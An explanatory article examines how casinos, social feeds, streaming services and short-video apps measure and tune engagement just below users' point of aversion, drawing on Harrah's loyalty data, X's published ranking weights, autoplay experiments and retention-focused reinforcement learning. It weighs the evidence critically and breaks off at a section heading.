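# Engagement-optimised digital products and the tuning of use to just below the point of aversion

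## What does it mean to keep use just below the point of aversion?

Keeping use just below the point of aversion means taking as much of a person's time and patience as they will bear without leaving. Social media feeds, mobile games, streaming services and chatbots usually earn more when people use them more, and the companies behind them run experiments all year to find out which designs raise use. Almost any of these designs can drive people away if taken too far. Readers abandon a feed that puts an advert after every post, and players mute or delete a game that sends ten notifications a day. A company that wants the most use over several years therefore has to watch what makes people leave as closely as what makes them stay, and doing both could produce a product that keeps use just below that point.

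Engagement is measured use of a product, such as time spent, sessions, clicks, likes and comments. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given period, say thirty days, and churn is the share who do not. The point of aversion is the level of fatigue, annoyance, cost or regret at which a person ends a session, turns a feature off or quits the product.

Companies learn about all of these from A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that give two groups of users different versions of a product. If one group gets videos that start by themselves and watches for longer, the company can credit the feature, because only chance decided who got it. A two-week test picks up the immediate increase in viewing but may miss an irritation that takes months to build. To detect slower effects like this, a company can use a holdout, in which it keeps one group of users on an old or unchanged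 version for months and compares them with everybody else.

Advertising and subscription businesses both need people to return, for slightly different reasons. A free app's income from one person is roughly the hours that person spends in it, times the adverts per hour, times the price of an advert. More hours bring in more money immediately, and when a person leaves, the app loses the income from all their future hours. A streaming service collects the same fee whether a subscriber watches for two hours a month or sixty, so its income from each subscriber depends on how long they keep paying. If 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months. If the rate falls to 4 per cent, the average rises to 25 months, and income per person rises by a quarter. Viewing time still matters to the company because people tend to cancel what they have stopped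 using. *Habit Forming Apps*, from Britain's Gambling Commission, ties the success of many technology companies to their ability to establish and maintain engagement.

### Casinos and the loyalty card

The clearest precedent for the practice is the casino loyalty programme. Schüll's *Addiction by Design* (2012), an anthropologist's study of machine gambling in Las Vegas, begins with Mollie, a hotel reservationist who had spent entire paychecks on two-day video poker binges. She no longer played to win, and put her winnings back into the machine to stay in what she called the machine zone, "where nothing else matters". A few months later, at an industry convention, Schüll heard game makers discuss this wish to keep playing in commercial terms, as "time-on-device". Much of that time came from people who lived nearby and played every week. Nearly 82 per cent of local gamblers in Las Vegas belonged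 to a loyalty club.

A casino club member puts a plastic card into the machine before playing and earns points towards free meals and rooms. In return, according to Schüll's *The Touch-point Collective*, the casino's tracking systems record the value of each bet, wins and losses, how fast the player presses the buttons, and even drinks and meals.

Harrah's Entertainment, an American casino chain later renamed Caesars, made the best-known use of these logs. It launched a card in 1997 and the next year hired Gary Loveman, a Harvard Business School professor, to run its operations. *Lucky Numbers*, Binkley's (2000) report for the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how Loveman's team calculated a "predicted lifetime value" for each cardholder, an estimate of what their gambling would be worth to Harrah's over the years. The team then tested offers against control groups. One group of frequent slot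 players from Jackson, Mississippi, received the usual $125 package of a free room, two steak meals and $30 of chips. A similar group received only $60 of chips and gambled far more. In another trial, offers that expired in consecutive two-week periods raised a group's average from 1.1 trips a month to 1.4. When a regular skipped a monthly visit, Harrah's "intervened" by writing or telephoning to offer a meal, a show ticket or cash.

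Loveman's own account in *Diamonds in the Data Mine* (2003) is consistent with this. He explained that Harrah's had stopped concentrating on what people spent in a single visit and looked at their potential worth over time. Customers who said they were very happy with Harrah's increased their gambling there by 24 per cent a year, while disappointed customers cut theirs by 10 per cent. These are correlations, and a person who is drifting away for other reasons may also report disappointment. Harrah's would write to or call a customer who used to spend $1,000 a month but had stayed away for three months, and would invite a customer who had lost money on the last visit to a special event.

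### The pain point

Popular writers tell a more dramatic story about the same company. In *Pain points* (2008), a short text promoting his book *Super Crunchers*, Ian Ayres wrote that Harrah's used dozens of facts about each customer's background and gambling history to predict how much that person could lose and still come back. As the losses approached this "pain point", a "Luck Ambassador" might tap the gambler on the shoulder and offer a free steak dinner. *The Cost of a Free Dinner* (James, 2008) summarised the book's explanation that Harrah's used regression, a standard statistical technique, to estimate the pain point from income and other details. *Slot machines in our pockets* (Leslie, 2016) retold the scene for a general audience, then turned directly to smartphones.

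Neither Loveman nor Binkley mentions a pain point or gives a threshold of loss, and in both accounts the free meal arrives after the customer has gone home. But both were writing before Harrah's began to approach gamblers during play. Chief Marketer's *Harrah's Woos Gamblers on the Floor* describes a test in East Chicago, Indiana, in which employees intercepted gamblers on a losing streak and offered them a free meal or another reward. A wider launch was due in the second half of 2004. *Technolgy Initiatives Play Pivotal Role for Harrah's Financial Fortunes* (Jones, 2004) reports that Loveman told an industry meeting in May 2004 that a new system could detect a player's losses "to the instant" and offer meals or show tickets.

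The fullest description from inside the company is a patent application, *Real-Time Marketing at Gaming Machines* (Norton, Stanley and colleagues, 2007), which proposed offers that would "dull the sting of losing players so they will return". Its sample rules use the theoretical win, the amount the casino expects to keep from a player's bets given the machine's odds. The casino makes a newcomer an offer once they have lost at least four times this amount and at least $50. If a first-time visitor bets a total of $1,000 on a machine that keeps 8 per cent on average, the theoretical win is $80, so the offer comes at a loss of $320. For a visitor who has bet only $100, four times the theoretical win is $32, so the $50 minimum applies. Regular customers must lose at least $100 that day and more than $1,000 over six months, and each loss must also be at least four times the theoretical win for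 that period.

This rule responds to bad luck, since a loss of four times the expected amount shows that the evening has gone unusually badly. Norton and colleagues justify acting on such a loss with research that new players who lose heavily on a first trip seldom come back. The multiple is the same for all customers, whatever their income. Their application leaves room for personal and demographic data, so Harrah's may well have gone on to estimate each customer's own limit. But the claims that Harrah's predicted individual limits and used income to do so rest on secondary accounts, as does the use of the phrase "pain point" to describe its method. Norton and colleagues wrote of "player loss mitigation rules". The company's own sources and the trade press do support the simpler claim that Harrah's tracked losses as they happened and compensated some losing players to make them feel better.

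The secondary accounts also disagree about what a pain point is. For Ayres, it is the loss after which a customer will not return, and the steak dinner takes the gambler away from the machine. Selinger, in *Inside the casino, the house is always watching*, recorded a different definition from Schüll, in which pain points are the events in a game that typically make a player decide to stop a session. In this account, the ambassador's bonus is there to keep the player playing. The point at which a player stops for the night can be far from the point at which they stop coming back, since many people leave after a modest loss and return another day. Norton and colleagues described both kinds of offer. Besides the payments for unlucky players, they proposed giving a free meal to someone who has played for hours as dinnertime approaches, so that the player eats in the casino and carries on afterwards.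 A later version of the patent, *Real-time marketing at gaming machines* (Norton, Stanley and colleagues, 2012), claims a voucher of this sort for profitable players whose sessions have passed a set length.

The popular story leaves out Schüll's point that players disliked the ambassadors, whose offers were meant to keep them in their seats, because the interruption broke their concentration. Game designers wanted to pay the bonus inside the game instead, but the law forbids casinos from changing the odds once a session has begun. Schüll described a workaround in which the machine pays out at the legal minimum, saves a little extra in a separate pot and releases it when the software detects that the player is close to stopping.

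Software makers have far more freedom than casinos to alter a product while someone is using it. The Harvard-hosted blog post *What games can teach us about justice* (2011) contrasts Caesars, which had to send an employee to console an unlucky newcomer, with online games, whose makers can adjust the rules so that newcomers win often enough to return. Chen deliberately carried casino methods over to software in *Lessons from the casino industry on engagement metrics and lifetime value*, which presented Harrah's cards and customer models as examples for people building web products. A lawyer in a California trial has since accused Meta and Google of designing their apps to behave like "digital casinos", KQED reported. The comparison is limited because a free feed has no equivalent of a slot machine's display of remaining credit to show users how much they have given up.

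### Stopping for now, switching off, leaving

The disagreement over the pain point is one example of a wider ambiguity. People can become averse to a product in at least three ways, each with its own threshold.

The mildest form of aversion is ending a session. This happens every day and does the company little harm if the person comes back. Some heavy gamblers hardly have a point at which they choose to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on Schüll's book, explains that researchers call it "playing to extinction" when a session ends only because the money is gone. Users of free apps have no bankroll to exhaust, so their limit is the length of the day. The same essay quotes Reed Hastings of Netflix, who said that the company competes with sleep.

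Switching off a channel is more serious. A person who turns off notifications or unsubscribes from emails may keep using the product, but the company loses its way of drawing them back, and most people never return to the settings page to restore it. The casino equivalent is the mailing list. According to *When casinos decide you're losing too much money*, Harrah's managers approached customers who had inadvertently revealed signs of a gambling problem and offered them a helpline number and a way to stop the company's mail. The newspapers also called this an "ambassador" programme, though its purpose was nearly the opposite of the luck ambassadors'.

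Quitting for good costs a company the most and is the hardest to detect. Few people announce it, so the company may have to infer it from inactivity. Norton and colleagues' rule for "Decliners" targeted valuable customers whose trips in the past month had fallen below half their monthly average for the previous three months. Customers may have decided to leave weeks before such a rule applies to them.

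A product can cross one of these thresholds while remaining far from another. Autoplay might keep a viewer up an hour past their intended bedtime every night without making them any more likely to cancel. A shopping app might send so many alerts that half its customers mute them, even though those customers' visits last as long as before. Saying that a company keeps people just below the point of aversion therefore means little without specifying which threshold.

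### Aiming at the edge, drifting there, or staying clear of it

How a product came to sit near such a point is a separate question. The most serious accusation is that companies aim for it, by estimating how much people will bear and setting the product just short of that. Evidence for this has to come from what people inside companies wrote, said or built. The evidence from Harrah's comes close. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced in part in *Gambling Science* (Jain, 2004), the company was researching ways to make people feel lucky even as they lost. Its payments to losers went to people who had been so unlucky that the casino had expected to win only a quarter as much from them, whereas its free dinners encouraged longer play. Together, the two could produce exactly what critics describe, but neither Loveman's article nor the rules that Norton and colleagues published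 states a goal of holding customers just below the point at which they would leave. Loveman also denied wanting addicted gamblers as customers, in an interview quoted in *There are four ways to get fired from Caesars* (Gelman, 2012). Internal documents from social media companies need separate examination.

A second possibility is that a product ends up just below the point of aversion without anyone aiming for it. A team might add one advert per screen, test the change, keep it because income rose, and repeat this every month. It would stop when another advert drove away enough people to cancel the gain, and so would find a limit without having estimated anyone's. Binkley's report contains an early example of how such a search might begin. Casino managers widely believed that gamblers notice slight changes in the odds of a slot machine. Loveman suspected that they do not, in which case a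 casino could worsen the odds a little and earn more, and Harrah's was studying the question. Whether repeated testing ends just below the point of aversion depends on what the company measures and for how long, which a formal model can make precise.

Most products may also stay well inside the limit. Companies with strong competitors have reason to leave a margin, because winning back a lost customer is expensive and the warning comes late. Loveman's figures on happy and disappointed customers support this, though they show only a correlation. A single setting also has to serve millions of people with different tolerances, so a level of advertising that drives out the least patient tenth may barely bother the rest. Low churn is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because people sometimes stay with products they would rather leave, whether because their friends are there or because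 the habit is strong. A company's retention figures don't distinguish them from people who are glad to be back.

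## How do feeds hold attention?

A feed holds attention with a ranking system that picks the posts or videos a person is most likely to react to, and an interface that leaves out the moments when the person might otherwise stop. Companies rarely publish details of the ranking, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) calls X, formerly Twitter, the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation code. X released an incomplete version in 2023, another in January 2026 and a much fuller one on 13 August 2026.

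### Choosing thirty-five posts

When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, the system loads what that person has recently liked, replied to and shared, and which accounts they follow. It then gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and others from strangers. X (2026) explains in the notes to its code that the system finds strangers' posts by turning the person's history and every post into lists of numbers, then looking for the posts whose numbers best match the person's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and anything the person has already seen.

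A larger neural network, adapted from X's Grok language model, next predicts how likely this person is to like, reply to, repost or click on each remaining post, and how likely they are to press "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code, counts about sixty predictions in all, including how many seconds the person will spend looking at the post. The system combines these predictions into a ranking score, which determines the post's place in the feed. It keeps the 50 highest-scoring posts and shows 35 of them. The other 15 are spares, because a final check for spam, violence and similar content will remove a few posts.

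Whatever the person does with those 35 posts enters their history and shapes the next batch. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the August release, relays X's comment that a reaction also influences recommendations to other people, mainly those who behave similarly. Negative reactions affect ranking only if the person came across the post in the home feed, which makes it harder for a group to push a post down the rankings by sharing a link and reporting it together.

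X writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from this system. The network learns from people's behaviour which topics or styles interest them, without employees specifying any. Employees still decide how much each predicted reaction counts towards the score, so these weights reflect the company's choices about engagement and annoyance.

### The ranking score

The usual formula multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

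score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of one reaction, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight the company gives to likes. A positive weight moves a post up the feed and a negative one moves it down.

In 2021, Ben Smith of the *New York Times* described an internal TikTok document in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*. The document gave a deliberately simplified version of the company's formula for ranking videos, with four terms: the probability of a like, the probability of a comment, the expected playing time and the probability that the person plays the video at all. Each was multiplied by a value that the document left out. All four terms reward engagement, so any allowance for annoyance must have been in the fuller version.

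X's formula has included predicted negative feedback since at least 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* welcomed the high weight on it, because it let people improve their feeds by telling the system what they did not want. Several sources record the 2023 weights, including Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* and ernests's *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. Antipov lists the weights from August 2026. The most recent set, from shortly after 24 November 2026, is in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads every release with the help of an AI model.

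| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | not listed |
| Copying the link to share it | not listed | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will react in a given way, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day to correct them. Reports need a large weight because they are rare. According to Antipov, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so with a weight of −1 reports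 would hardly affect the order.

The same mistake underlies a more serious claim about the 2023 weights, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. From this, ernests inferred that controversial posts systematically outrank agreeable ones. But if a viewer is 50 times as likely to like a post as to reply to it, likes still contribute more to the post's score. The weights alone don't determine whether the formula favours arguments, because that also depends on how often people reply to them.

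### How a small chance of annoyance changes the order

Suppose the system is comparing two posts for a viewer, an angry thread about refereeing and a friend's holiday photos. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are X's from August 2026.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Thread: probability | Thread: points | Photographs: probability | Photographs: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
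| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.0300 | 12% | 0.0600 |
| Reply | 5 | 3% | 0.1500 | 1.4% | 0.0700 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.0100 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| *Positive reactions only* | | | *0.1900* | | *0.1400* |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% | −0.0864 | 0.04% | −0.0173 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.0234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 |
| **Ranking score** | | | **0.0802** | | **0.1204** |

If only positive reactions counted, the thread would rank well above the photographs, because the viewer is twice as likely to reply to it. Including the negative terms puts the photographs first, although the chance that the viewer will press "not interested" on the thread is only one in five hundred. Any chance above about one in a thousand is enough to change the order.

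The negative weights lower a post's score for predicted annoyance, but enough predicted engagement can offset this. A 1 per cent chance of "not interested" lowers the score by 0.432 points, and a chance of about 9 per cent that the viewer will reply makes up the difference. So the feed will show people some posts that the system predicts will irritate them. This is a form of balancing engagement against aversion, using weights that X chose, but the aversion is to a single post. X's published list of predicted reactions doesn't include closing the app or deleting the account, so this part of the system does not directly estimate how close someone is to leaving.

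Viewing time also adds to a post's score, at 0.004 points per second in the August code. Thirty seconds of expected viewing would add 0.12, as much as the photographs' entire score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating such comparisons as exact, since the system may rescale its predictions before adding them. Even so, the small weight on viewing time can matter a great deal because it applies to every post.

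After adding up each post's score, X adjusts it further. Any post whose negative terms outweigh its positive ones goes into a narrow band just above zero, below everything else. When several candidate posts are by the same author, the highest-scoring keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 per cent, the one after that 43.75 per cent, and so on down to a minimum of 25 per cent. Posts by strangers lose a quarter of their score. A final step spreads similar posts apart. These adjustments compensate for the fact that the network scores each post independently of the other candidates. Seven excellent posts about the same match would all score highly, although few people want to read seven in a row.

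### The weights keep moving

X changes these settings often. By Mick's count, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the latest release. The penalty has grown in absolute terms, as Mick says, but it has shrunk slightly relative to the weight on a like, which rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty was 86 times the weight of a like in August and is now 79 times. Whether viewers see more or fewer irritating posts as a result also depends on how the other weights and the predictions of viewers' reactions have changed.

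Some changes to feeds respond to what people post. Social Media Today's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) told brands that the best way to reach more people was to make posts others would reshare. Advice like this changes what people publish, and a feed that rewards predicted replies soon fills with posts whose writers beg for replies. X has begun to label such posts, with the description "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post". Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force, because one of the switches is missing from the public code.

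These gaps are the main reason for caution about X's openness. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, Messing described the 2023 release as highly redacted and doubted that anyone could learn much from it. Researchers told Engadget much the same about the code released in January 2026. The August release partly addressed this criticism by adding the weights in use and the network's training code. But it still doesn't show what the network has learned about any particular person, or which experiments led X to choose those weights.

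### Taking away the places to stop

A good ranking gives people a reason to carry on, and the interface also removes points where they might stop. People tend to look up and consider doing something else when they reach the last page of a newspaper or the closing credits of a television episode. Researchers call these points stopping cues.

Infinite scroll removes the end of the page by fetching more posts before the reader reaches the bottom. Filters discard posts the reader has already seen, so the feed keeps showing new ones. With a paged list, readers have to press a button every twenty or so items, so they make a small decision to continue each time.

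Autoplay goes further, because it continues when the person does nothing. As a Netflix episode approaches its credits, a button for the next one appears, and the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer acts. Netflix turns this on by default. Viewers can turn it off only in their account settings in a web browser, although most of them watch on a television. TikTok also starts each video automatically, but the viewer has to swipe to reach the next one, which leaves them slightly more choice.

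Pull-to-refresh, in which a person drags the top of the feed down to load new posts, gives people something to do when they run out of news. On X, it provides less new material than it seems to. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and someone who refreshes within that time will usually get another selection from the same store.

Streaks give people a reason to return to an app every day. The app counts the days in a row on which someone has completed a lesson or exchanged messages with a friend, and resets the count to zero if they miss one, so a single day off erases a 200-day streak. Unlike a better ranking, a streak can bring people back without making the visit more enjoyable, because it only adds a penalty for staying away.

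### Is a feed like a slot machine?

Critics often say that feeds hook people the way slot machines do, through unpredictable rewards. The idea comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on reinforcement schedules, the rules that determine when an action earns a reward. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a pigeon might get food after every tenth peck. On a variable-ratio schedule, it might get food after ten pecks on average, but the number varies unpredictably. On an interval schedule, the bird gets food for its first peck after a fixed or varying wait, and pecks during the wait earn nothing. Variable-ratio schedules produce fast pecking with few pauses, and the birds keep pecking long after the food has stopped. Slot machines work on the variable-ratio principle, because any press of the button might pay out.

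Scrolling fits this description fairly well. Each swipe takes a little effort, and something funny or interesting turns up after an unpredictable number of swipes. Checking for likes fits it less well and is closer to a variable-interval schedule, under which animals respond steadily but more slowly. Likes arrive when other people give them, so someone who looks ten times in an hour gets no more than someone who looks once.

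Slot machines and feeds are also unpredictable for different reasons. The maker of a slot machine sets the odds in advance, so losing spins are part of the design. A feed's ranking system is designed to put the highest-scoring posts first, and the steps that X describes include no rule for holding good posts back to make them rarer. Dull posts appear mostly because the network predicted wrongly or there was nothing better to show. The person scrolling may feel the same pull either way. But a feed's unpredictability is weak evidence that anyone wanted it, and better predictions would make the feed less like a slot machine and probably harder to stop using.

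Lindström and colleagues tested part of the comparison in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021). They analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms to see whether likes affected how soon each person posted again. A model of reward learning fitted the data well. In such models, an animal that has been getting food at a high rate acts sooner, because it would miss more food by waiting. People likewise posted sooner when they had been getting likes at a higher rate. An online experiment with 176 participants then showed that likes caused this kind of change in behaviour. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024), by da Silva Pinho and colleagues, found that adolescents' posting responds more strongly to likes than adults' does.

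These results show that people learn from likes, but not that likes work like a slot machine. Someone who tells more jokes because friends laugh is also responding to reward, and few people would call that compulsive. The slot-machine comparison depends on rewards being unpredictable, whereas the model used the average rate of likes. To test the comparison properly, researchers would have to give two groups the same number of rewards, regular for one and irregular for the other, and see which group kept going longer. Both studies also concern posting, while most people spend nearly all their time on social media reading and watching.

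### Switching the features off

Companies constantly run A/B tests on features like these and publish few of the results. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on Netflix's autoplay from outside the company. They recruited 76 adults in the United States who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. A random half switched it off for between 10 and 17 days in the summer of 2023, and the other half left it on. A browser extension checked that people kept to their setting. Afterwards the participants downloaded their Netflix viewing records and gave them to the researchers, who therefore did not have to rely on anyone's memory.

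Without autoplay, people watched Netflix for 21 minutes less per day than the comparison group, after adjusting for each group's viewing over the previous six months. This is a large effect, given that the average before the study was about 50 minutes a day. Their sessions were also almost 18 minutes shorter. Both groups watched more during the study than before it, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by much less. Session length is clearer evidence of an effect because it stayed about the same for people who kept autoplay and fell for those who turned it off.

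The rest of the data suggest how autoplay does this. Without autoplay, the gap between episodes grew by 24 seconds, about the time it takes to find the remote control and decide whether to continue. One participant realised they must be on their third episode of the evening because they had started an episode by hand three times. Of the different points of aversion, autoplay delays the one at which people stop for the night. The study found no sign that it affects how soon they come back, as the time between sessions did not change measurably.

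The true effect may be smaller. Netflix records what it plays, whether or not anyone is watching, and several participants said they used it to fall asleep. With autoplay on, episodes that play while a viewer sleeps count as viewing time, so nobody may have been watching for some of the 21 minutes. The participants also knew which setting they had. The statistical comparison used 164 overlapping slices of past viewing, but six months contain only about sixteen separate 11-day periods, so the result is less certain than the number of slices suggests. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the figure is nearer to 5 minutes or 20, but shorter sessions and longer gaps would be expected if autoplay works by sparing people a decision.

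Participants disagreed about whether they wanted autoplay. Before the study, 95 per cent felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, yet 62 per cent disliked having content continue automatically, although all of them had the setting on. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to restore it and a third planned to leave it off. Some of those who planned to restore it valued the convenience, while others preferred what they were used to, like the participant who said "I like putting things back like they were". UChicago News' *Does Netflix chill our free will* describes an earlier interview study by some of the same researchers, in which one viewer felt a need to "race to turn it off" before the next episode began. Most people in that study watched to manage their mood and were often bored, exhausted or unhappy when they sat down, a state in which five seconds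 is a short time to decide against another episode.

Autoplay also appears to steer people towards new programmes. Netflix plays trailers and clips automatically, and in Schaffner and colleagues' records these made up 46 per cent of items played but less than 2 per cent of playing time. Participants had already seen promotional material for 60 per cent of the new titles they started. This correlation doesn't show that the promotions influenced their choices, because Netflix promotes what it expects people to watch anyway.

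Researchers have also tested feeds without ranking. For three months around the 2020 American election, Meta let an academic team give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues reported that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms than users who kept the ranked feed. People with the newest-first feed could still scroll as far as they liked, so the choice and order of posts must hold a good deal of attention on their own. Because the experiment removed the ranking entirely, it gives little evidence of how much any single weight contributes. It also did not establish whether people left sooner because the feed had become worse or because they had seen what they came for.

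## How do companies notice that people are tiring, and keep them from leaving?

Companies detect tiredness from behaviour, such as shorter visits, longer gaps between visits or a run of lost games. They respond by changing what comes next, such as a video's topic, a puzzle's difficulty or an opponent's strength. Some video apps and game publishers have built systems to predict whether someone will leave or come back, which X's published ranking code does not do.

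### Getting bored of a topic

Satiation is the fall in the value of further content as a person consumes more of it. A football fan enjoys the first clip of a match more than the fifth, and enjoys football again after a break. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, describe this with a model in which each topic has its own satiation level, s. Without the random noise, the model is:

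next s = γ × (s + u)

value of showing the topic = b − (λ × s)

Here u is 1 if the system has just shown the topic and 0 otherwise. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The topic's value to a viewer with no satiation is b, and λ is how strongly satiation reduces that value.

Suppose football has b = 10, λ = 4 and γ = 0.5. The first clip is worth 10. Satiation then rises to 0.5, so a second clip in a row is worth 8, a third 7, and later ones approach 6. If the system shows something else after the first clip, satiation falls back to 0.25 and the next football clip is worth 9. Suppose also that a fresh cooking video is worth 7.5. With three slots to fill, the system could do any of these:

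| Plan | First | Second | Third | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Football every time | 10 | 8 | 7 | 25 |
| Whatever is worth most now | Football, 10 | Football, 8 | Cooking, 7.5 | 25.5 |
| Rest football early | Football, 10 | Cooking, 7.5 | Football, 9 | 26.5 |

The best plan changes topic while the viewer would still prefer more football. This loses half a point in the second slot but gains a point and a half in the third.

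Liu and colleagues prove that when all topics are equally appealing and equally tiring, it is optimal to show whichever topic is worth most at that moment, which results in rotating through the topics. Otherwise the system has to plan ahead, which quickly becomes slow. Finding the best sequence of 30 items from five topics took their computer 1,610 seconds, while planning up to 15 items at a time took under two seconds and did about as well. The system also has to learn how quickly a person tires. Their algorithm does this by showing one topic many times in a row, which itself tires the person. Liu and colleagues tested all this on simulated data, without human viewers.

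*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) warns that too much novelty in recommendations can also make people disengage or retreat to what they know. It uses records of film ratings and music listening to examine how people respond as recommendations become less familiar, and treats the limit on novelty as different for each person.

The viewer in Liu and colleagues' model gets bored but never leaves. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) describes simulated users that can leave. They are run by language models, and a company could test recommendations on them. Each simulated user starts a session with a fatigue budget and leaves when it reaches zero. Each action uses up a base amount times a multiplier, which is lower for more interesting pages. If the base amount is 2 and the multiplier runs from 0.5 to 1.5, a budget of 30 lasts for 30 fascinating pages or 10 dull ones. The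 formula is an assumption about how people tire, and results from these simulated users are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Learning from a reward that arrives tomorrow

A company can also measure whether people come back, and adjust the feed to bring them back sooner. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) explains how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, does this.

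Return visits are hard to learn from. A like comes within seconds and applies to one video, whereas a return comes hours or days later, after the person has watched dozens. Cai and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, in which a player can't tell from a win which moves led to it. Returns also depend on things outside the app, such as weekends and the news, and heavy users come back quickly whatever the app shows them.

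Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Whenever someone's app requests another six videos, the software chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, which determine how much predicted watch time, likes, follows, comments and so on count towards each video's ranking score. X publishes a single list of such weights. Kuaishou's software picks a new set for each request, based on the person's age, gender, location and recent behaviour. When the person leaves and later reopens the app, the software records the gap. It tries to minimise the total

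T₁ + (0.95 × T₂) + (0.95² × T₃) + …

where T₁ is the gap after this visit, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. Gaps further in the future count for slightly less.

Waiting for real gaps between visits would make learning very slow, so Kuaishou trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate this total from the person's situation and the chosen weights. The estimate lets the software compare two sets of weights immediately, and the software corrects the critic when the real gap is known. The software also divides each gap by roughly the length it expected. Someone who usually returns after 20 hours and comes back after 10 scores 0.5, while someone who usually returns after 2 hours and takes 4 scores 2. Lower is better, so the first person's visit counts as a success, even though that person stayed away longer. Kuaishou also trains separate versions for heavy and light users, because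 heavy users would otherwise dominate the learning.

The software also gets an immediate reward for watch time, likes and other reactions. Cai and colleagues justify this by saying that immediate reactions are correlated with returning to the app. The correlation may hold on average, but it is least reliable for someone who watches until three in the morning and then avoids the app for a week. For its choices that night, the software would be rewarded for the hours of viewing and penalised for the long gap afterwards.

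In a live experiment, Kuaishou compared this system with an older automatic method of searching for good weights. After about 100 days, people with the new system opened the app 0.45 per cent more often, and there were 0.2 per cent more daily users. Next-day retention rose by 0.053 per cent and seventh-day retention by 0.063 per cent. The gains built up slowly for 80 days and then jumped, so a two-week test would have missed most of them. Cai and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

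These effects are tiny for one person. Someone who would have opened the app 1,000 times opened it four or five more times. But *SaFRO* (2026), a paper about Kuaishou's search page, reports that the app has over 400 million daily users, and 0.2 per cent of 400 million is 800,000 people. The comparison group also had a feed Kuaishou had already tuned, so the experiment shows how much one method of tuning improves on another, but little about how much of people's use depends on tuning as a whole.

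### Later experiments

Recent industrial papers report gains of a similar size. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that tries to strengthen viewers' relationships with particular creators. Kuaishou gave it to a fifth of its short-video users in November and December 2024. Watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. The paper calls the retention gain highly significant because it reflects "millions of additional active users". This must be an exaggeration or a count of visits over many days, because an app would need nearly five billion users for a gain of 0.021 per cent to add even one million people.

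According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning is often difficult to train and to use across different parts of an app. It is easier to find an early behaviour that predicts whether people will return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest, where people collect images, began to account for whether users would come back to the images they saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million people in each group, clicks on saved images rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent. The effect was larger over seven days than on the same day.

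Platforms can also use the timing of likes to keep people from leaving. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) treats a like late in a video as a sign of deeper appreciation than an early one. A short-video platform that gave more weight to late likes increased its measure of seven-day retention by 0.12 per cent. A further change, based on when in a video people tend to react, brought the total gain to 0.162 per cent, which the paper equates to about a million more daily users.

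Some systems are meant for people who have already left. When a company advertises its app, it has a fraction of a second to decide how much to bid to show each person an advert, and it can bid better if it can predict whether that person will stay. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (2026) presents a way for a short-video platform to make this prediction before it bids. The predictions improved most for people who had uninstalled the app. Deleting an app is a strong sign of aversion, but the company may still try to win those users back.

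### Making the game easier

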